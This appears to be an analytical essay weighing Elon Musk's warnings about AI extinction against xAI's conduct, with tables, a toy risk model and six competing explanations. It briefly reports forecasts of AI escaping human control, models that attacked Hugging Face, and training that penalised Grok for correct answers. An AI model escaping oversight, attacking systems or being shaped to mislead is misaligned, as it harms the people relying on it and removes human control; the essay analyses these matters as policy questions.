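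| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promised on 12 September, at work by November | Promised on 12 September | Musk endorsed the warning but not the plan |
| Federal safety law | Proposed principles for one in November | Supports mandatory national requirements | Musk said more regulation might be needed over time |
| Model held back after the essay | Not confirmed | Rollout halted on 28 September | Not confirmed |
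| Auditor and board committee under the accord | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

xAI had an early opportunity to try Musk's own idea, because it released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, a week after he proposed it. A one-week review by competitors could have started the day he spoke. He had said that peer testing could begin immediately, and xAI didn't need anyone's agreement to offer its own model first. The safety records it announced for Grok 4.7 were its own claims, which by Musk's standard is homework that the student has graded.

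International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reported in October that Musk had again called for rival laboratories to check each other's models before release. The insult in the headline helps his case, since companies that distrust each other have more reason to look hard for faults.

While supporting a slowdown, Musk kept expanding his AI business. He spoke to the All-In Summit from Memphis, where he was living in a trailer and helping to install chips for xAI's data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he had projected that 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity could bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year. According to Constantin, he described SpaceX as a superintelligence company on 4 October, when he agreed to rename xAI to match Trump's new vocabulary.

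Buying chips doesn't contradict a slowdown as Amodei defined it, because a company can use them to serve customers or study safety, and Anthropic was growing too. Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are developing, is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Musk told the summit that existing factories were running at nearly full capacity, and that the choice was to build Terafab or stop scaling up. A chip shortage is one of the few things that slows every AI company without requiring them to agree to it. Two days after endorsing Amodei's warning, Musk explained how he planned to end the shortage. He had already ordered equipment for a research plant in Austin, and hoped it would produce something useful by the end of 2027.

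## Which view of the danger fits the record

Musk says that AI might kill everyone, and he is building it as fast as he can. At least six explanations could reconcile the two, and they lead to different expectations about what he would do:

1. Taking part: AI is coming whatever Musk does, so he may as well join in and influence it. He would then build AI, and take more care over it than his competitors.
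2. Truth-seeking: the danger is an AI whose makers train it to believe or tell falsehoods. Honesty would then come first at xAI.
3. Rival control: the danger is AI in the hands of somebody Musk distrusts. He would then start competitors and try to hold back the leader.
4. Restraint: slowing down works only if everyone does it. He would then keep building, but back rules that cover every developer.
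5. China: losing the AI race to China would be worse than the risks of hurrying. He would then oppose anything that slows American companies alone.
6. Self-interest: money and power decide what he does, whatever he believes. He would then act on his warnings only when it cost him little.

Musk himself makes the arguments about taking part in AI development, truth-seeking and control by rivals. Others argue more fully for restraint and for beating China, and his critics argue that he acts out of self-interest.

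### Whether taking part helps

When Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* asked Musk in July 2026 about competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, he said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". The News International quoted him as saying that you could "be sad about it or join the club". In October he described the same choice to Walter Isaacson, as one between watching and taking part. In Huxiu's translation, he added that taking part might let him correct the models' course.

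Musk can consistently believe that nobody can prevent AI and that one developer could make it turn out better, as long as its character isn't settled. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killing him. He said yes, supposing he couldn't do anything about it. With AI, he said, people could try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome".

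But joining the race can also raise that probability, because another competitor leaves everyone less time to be careful. A simple calculation shows how much xAI would have to achieve to make up for this. It uses four quantities:

- p is the risk of catastrophe if Musk stays out
- d is the risk that xAI adds by speeding up the race
- q is the chance that xAI's choices decide the outcome
- r is the share of the risk that xAI's care removes if they do

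If Musk joins, the risk is (p + d)(1 − qr). Joining helps only if that is less than p, so d must be less than p × qr / (1 − qr).

Suppose p and q are both 0.2 and r is 0.25. Then d must stay below about 0.0105, so if xAI adds more than about one percentage point to the risk, Musk would have done better to stay out. Only p matches a figure Musk has given, and only loosely, because xAI was already in the race when he gave it. The other values are illustrative. A q of 0.2 treats xAI as one of five companies with an equal chance of deciding the outcome.

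With p still at 0.20, other assumptions give very different limits:

| Situation | q | r | Most risk xAI can add (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| xAI falls far behind | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| xAI takes a clear lead | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.86 |
| xAI is only slightly more careful than others | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| xAI is no more careful than others | Any | 0 | None |
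| xAI is less careful than others | 0.2 | −0.25 | Joining does harm even if xAI adds nothing |

Musk's estimate of p does almost nothing to justify xAI, because the case for joining the race hardly depends on the size of p. On the starting assumptions, xAI can raise the risk by about 5 per cent of its previous level, whatever that was, before joining does more harm than good. Someone who puts the danger at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should therefore agree about joining, provided they agree about xAI's influence, its care and the proportion by which its racing raises the risk.

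Musk himself has supplied some of the evidence on d by saying that his founding of OpenAI accelerated AI. A defender can answer that a second laboratory changes a near-monopoly far more than one extra laboratory changes a crowded field, so xAI added less in 2023 than OpenAI did in 2015. This is probably the best point in Musk's favour. But xAI is a very large competitor. SpaceX paid $60 billion for one coding company in August 2026 to help xAI catch up, and Musk is planning a chip factory to end a shortage that slows everybody.

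The quantities also depend on one another. A company far behind the leaders adds little to the race but also has little say in how it ends. To raise q, xAI has to catch up, which also raises d. Being careful takes time, so raising r may lower q.

Musk has spent heavily to raise q, with mixed results. In December 2025 he told xAI's staff that the company could become the market leader if it survived the next two to three years, according to *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* (Shibu, 2025). Three months later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Fortune (2026).

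The weakest part of the argument is r, which depends on how careful xAI is compared with the company it displaces. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored xAI at 0.65 for safety and Anthropic at 2.66, so r is probably negative if xAI displaces Anthropic. If it displaces DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, r might be slightly positive. Nothing suggests that r would be as high as 0.25 if xAI displaced one of the leading American companies.

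Musk could reply that r should describe xAI when its choices matter most, and that the company's safeguards have improved since 2025. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused dangerous hacking requests more often than its competitors did. This reply is fair, but those tests concern malicious use. Musk expects humans to lose control of AI within ten years, yet xAI published less about that risk in the summer of 2026 than it had in the spring.

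Owning a frontier laboratory may also give Musk influence over other companies, which the calculation leaves out. He told Minton Beddoes that he had talked for a few hours with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before Hassabis published his plan for an AI standards body. People probably listen to Musk more because he owns a competitor. But he met Barack Obama and helped found OpenAI before he owned an AI company, so he didn't need xAI to be heard.

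### What Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff

In August 2026 Musk reportedly made a more aggressive version of the argument in a video meeting with the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI tools for programmers that SpaceX had just bought. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing.

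Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* relays more of the story, which came from five anonymous insiders. Musk supposedly said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to "build the technology before other companies did" (*The Information*'s wording, not Musk's). He probably did say something like the prediction, since it matches what he had said in public a few weeks earlier. The conclusion about SpaceX is harder to check, and a speech meant to motivate new employees isn't the best evidence of his considered view.

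Landymore (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that the reasoning "makes zero sense". He saw no reason it would matter who built AI first if it is bound to escape control.

Landymore gave up too soon. Parents lose control of their children but still influence what kind of adults they become. Musk made this comparison in court in April, likening AI to a very smart child that you can't control once it grows up, though you can teach it to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If whoever builds the first uncontrollable AI permanently sets its values, it matters enormously who that is.

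But this justifies racing only if much else is also true. The first such AI must keep its advantage, so that a better-behaved one arriving a few months later would make no difference. xAI must know how to give an AI lasting values, and Grok's history gives little reason to believe it does. Those values must also be better than the ones Anthropic or Google would choose.

Landymore noted that Musk, as reported, didn't argue coherently that only his company could build AI safely. Without some claim that xAI would do it better, r is zero, and rushing to be first only increases d. xAI could also take part without being first. Musk's public argument would justify a cautious company that stayed close enough to the frontier to have some influence, but the reported remark would justify almost any speed.

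### AI in a rival's hands

Fear of what a competitor would do with AI could justify that speed, and it is Musk's oldest reason for building AI. He testified in April that he had once asked Larry Page of Google what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Musk's account in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk remembers Google having all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time.

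If Page said this and meant it, Musk was reasonable to want a competitor to Google. Fear of AI in the wrong hands explains why he wanted a majority stake in OpenAI, sued its leaders and founded xAI after falling out with them. It also explains why he might neglect safety documents, since someone who thinks he is preventing that outcome will put winning first.

But Musk has also helped Anthropic, the leading AI company. According to Huxiu, he told Isaacson that he had supplied it with computing power when it urgently needed more. Someone who feared every powerful competitor would have let Anthropic run short.

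Before agreeing to the deal, Musk met Anthropic's team to judge their character. He told Minton Beddoes that nobody he had met there had "set off my evil detector". He seems to fear particular people, above all Page and Sam Altman, rather than competitors in general. That fear is consistent with the deal, but it weakens the case for racing. If Anthropic is ahead and its people are well-intentioned, Musk has less need to overtake it.

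Musk's forecasts further weaken the case that the danger is a rival controlling AI. When Minton Beddoes asked him about sharing his equity with ordinary Americans, he said that once AI was in charge, "controlling companies won't really matter". If so, a bad owner is dangerous for only a few years, unless that owner can permanently shape the AI's values. The case therefore depends on the same assumption as the Cursor remark, that an owner can shape those values permanently.

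### Restraint that covers everyone

Many people who build AI say they can't stop alone. Isaacson, who has been interviewing them for his podcast, describes them as feeling trapped in a race that none of them can pause, according to EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). In 2023, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said much the same about the heads of the big laboratories.

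Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he believes this, because the bill would have covered both xAI and its main competitors. In July, Minton Beddoes also asked him about the export controls that the US government had used a month earlier to restrict Anthropic's Mythos, and Musk said, "I think they should have that power." He added that Amazon, not anyone in government, had spotted the danger and called the White House.

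So Musk accepts that a government may sometimes stop a release, which most of his political allies do not accept in principle. This makes his peer-testing plan stronger than a purely voluntary one.

His plan still has a large gap because it may not include OpenAI. In July he said he would set aside personal differences and talk to his competitors if he had to. But when Isaacson asked in October whether OpenAI could join the scheme, Musk said, in Huxiu's translation, that it would be difficult because OpenAI had destroyed the necessary trust. Without OpenAI, the scheme would not bind everyone, and it would leave out the company whose models attacked Hugging Face.

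xAI did less for safety than its competitors, and a belief in collective restraint doesn't excuse that. Such a belief explains only why a company might refuse to do more than others. xAI published its safety results for Grok 4 six weeks late, despite the commitments it had signed in Seoul. It also isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, where its main competitors share warnings about threats. It could have published on time or joined the forum without slowing down unilaterally.

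### The argument about China

David Sacks argues that beating China matters most. In June 2026 he warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead by regulating too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the same grounds (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

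If Sacks is right about the lead, the 90-day testing window in the draft order of May 2026 equalled a third or half of it. The actual loss of lead would have been much smaller, because a company can keep training its next model while the government tests the last one. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises the further argument that regulation might slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on the pace of American progress.

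Musk takes Chinese competition seriously. In August 2026 he called China the strongest competitor his AI company had faced, according to the Chinese news site 环球网's *马斯克：AI领域中国是SpaceX AI迄今最强竞争对手* (2026). But that doesn't mean he thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than the risk of extinction.

Minton Beddoes gave Musk several chances to say so. She asked whether he worried about China getting ahead, and suggested that an authoritarian government with a big lead in AI would be alarming. He answered with facts about electricity, computer chips and boxing robots. He thought China had a good chance of leading at some point, and that stopping American companies from using Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, wouldn't prevent it. He wanted Chinese developers to take part in testing other companies' models.

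His allies therefore make the China argument much more than he does. His forecast also makes it harder to defend xAI on the grounds of its influence, because q falls as a Chinese company becomes more likely to lead.

### Money, power and sincere belief

Altman says Musk sued OpenAI to hobble it and benefit xAI, as Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported during the trial. But Altman was a defendant, and Musk could have hoped both to help xAI and to make AI safer.

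The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff set out a broader theory in their book *Muskism*, which they discussed with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in a podcast (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026). In Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they argue that Musk tries to escape laws that limit his businesses but wants governments to be both strong and dependent on his companies, a relationship they call "state symbiosis".

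Their theory fits Musk's politics better than the idea that he simply favors deregulation. It explains why he could sue states over AI laws while selling Grok to the Pentagon, and why his alliance with Trump survived the government's forceful treatment of Anthropic in June. It doesn't predict his support for SB 1047, which would have limited his own business without making California more dependent on it.

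Self-interest fits two views of Musk's warnings. He may believe them but seldom let them affect his decisions, or he may use them to hold back competitors, attract staff and customers, and make his products seem powerful.

The dates suggest that Musk is sincere, because he made his remark about the demon before he had any AI company to promote. Some of his statements are also bad for his businesses. He told Ted Cruz that killer robots might annihilate humanity while Tesla was trying to build billions of robots. In October 2026 he told Tesla owners that xAI's training sometimes penalised Grok for correct answers.

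The pause letter and the lawsuit against OpenAI are the best evidence that Musk also uses his warnings for business advantage, because either would have hurt a competitor if it had succeeded. He could have done this while sincerely fearing AI.

In July Musk complained about how Anthropic had presented Mythos: "You've literally told them to be scared, and then you release the scary thing." The criticism applies at least as well to his own conduct, because Anthropic at first withheld Mythos, while xAI released Grok 4 to everybody before publishing any safety results.

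Musk's financial interest in AI has grown since he endorsed SB 1047. Minton Beddoes observed that SpaceX, judging by its prospectus, seemed to expect the overwhelming share of its revenue to come from AI. Musk answered that money won't matter in 2036, and later said that his wealth mainly gives him control over his companies' direction. If so, his interests lie more in control than in profit, and a strict safety law would limit that control even if it cost him nothing.

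### The six explanations and nine cases

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts what Musk or xAI did, and "contradicts" means it predicts something else. "Neutral" covers cases that are irrelevant to the explanation, give evidence both for and against it, or depend on disputed facts.

| Case | Taking part | Truth-seeking | Rival control | Restraint | China | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
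| Signing the pause letter, 2023 | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Contradicts | Fits |
| Founding xAI, 2023 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| Backing SB 1047, 2024 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| xAI's safety framework, 2025–26 | Contradicts | Contradicts | Neutral | Contradicts | Neutral | Fits |
| Releasing Grok 4 without safety results, 2025 | Contradicts | Neutral | Fits | Contradicts | Neutral | Fits |
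| The sexualised images, 2025–26 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | Neutral | Contradicts | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| The order on testing models, May 2026 | Contradicts | Neutral | Neutral | Contradicts | Neutral | Fits |
| The call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Contradicts | Fits |

Several of these marks are open to dispute. Musk's support for SB 1047 contradicts self-interest, even though he said only that California should "probably" pass it, because the bill would have imposed audits, an off switch and possible fines on xAI as well as OpenAI. A cynic would say that his support fits self-interest because OpenAI opposed the bill, but he could have annoyed OpenAI in ways that burdened xAI less.

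xAI's safety framework partly fits the truth-seeking view, because it set a limit on lying. But someone who believed that lying drives AI insane would have set a much stricter limit, and would not have released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded even xAI's lax limit.

Musk's testimony contradicts the idea that truth-seeking makes AI safe. He told the jury that the only way to prevent disaster was to keep AI away from people seeking profit. If that is right, an honest AI built for profit would still be deadly. His admission that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology in training is also evidence against that idea.

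Musk says he joined the race to influence it, but his conduct over the testing order conflicts with that aim whichever version of events is true. When he spoke to Trump that day, he either argued against government vetting or, by his own account, didn't know what the order contained. His conduct also conflicts with a belief in restraint, because there is no sign that he asked for a compulsory version, which would have bound everyone.

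Musk's founding of xAI counts neither for nor against restraint, because existing developers can use the belief that nobody should stop alone as an excuse to continue, but that belief doesn't explain why an outsider would start. The September slowdown is also neutral, because Musk proposed safety tests for every leading developer but disowned Amodei's plan to limit the pace of progress.

Self-interest fits seven of the nine cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because self-interest would fit most things the head of any AI company does. Critics accused Amodei of it when he asked for a slowdown, and they could have done the same if he had refused one. SB 1047, which self-interest doesn't fit, is more informative than several of the cases it does. The cases also overlap, since xAI's framework and the launch of Grok 4 both reflect how much care the company took in 2025.

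### What can be combined and what is left over

Taking part, truth-seeking and rival control fit together well. Suppose someone believed that AI is coming and will escape human control, that its values will then decide everything, and that competitors are teaching their models to lie. They would hurry to build an honest AI first, and would care more about fighting political bias than about publishing model cards. These beliefs would explain much of what Musk has done since 2023, as well as the Cursor remark.

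But such a person would be stricter about honesty than about anything else, and xAI wasn't. Self-interest helps explain why. Musk may hold these beliefs sincerely but give in to commercial pressure when acting on them would delay a product. A belief in restraint can then explain his support for SB 1047, which would have imposed the same delays on his main competitors.

Other combinations of views conflict. A person can't consistently believe that China must lose no matter what and that Chinese companies should test unreleased American models. Racing to be first is hard to reconcile with restraint, because a company that gets far ahead has the most to lose from an agreement. If keeping profit out of AI were the only way to survive, building it through a for-profit company would be indefensible.

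xAI has often been badly organised, which isn't part of any of the six explanations. It missed its own deadline for a safety framework, and Musk admitted in March 2026 that he had built the company wrongly. According to Huxiu, he told Isaacson that politics and his work in government had distracted him from the company. Some of what looks like indifference to safety in 2025 may have been poor management. That would be easier to fix, but still worrying in a company building something its owner thinks could kill everyone.

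Musk's behavior has also changed. He stayed out of AI for years after leaving OpenAI, backed binding legislation (SB 1047) in 2024, and by September 2026 was asking only for voluntary tests to begin with. An explanation that fits his support for SB 1047 may not fit his conduct two years later, when he was running a much larger AI business.

He also wants to see what happens. At the launch of Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would still like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). A year later he told Minton Beddoes, "I just like building things." Curiosity or pleasure in building could keep a person working on something he fears, though neither is a theory of how to prevent extinction.

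The last awkward fact is that Musk told Minton Beddoes he wants to carry consciousness into the future "to the maximum degree possible", and had told Dwarkesh Patel in February that this would "ideally" include human intelligence. Musk is much more attached to humanity than Page was in Musk's story about the "specieist" insult. But someone who cares most about consciousness could accept a higher risk of human extinction than most people would, as long as something conscious survived. The explanations that take Musk's fear at face value all depend on the assumption that he would not accept that higher risk.
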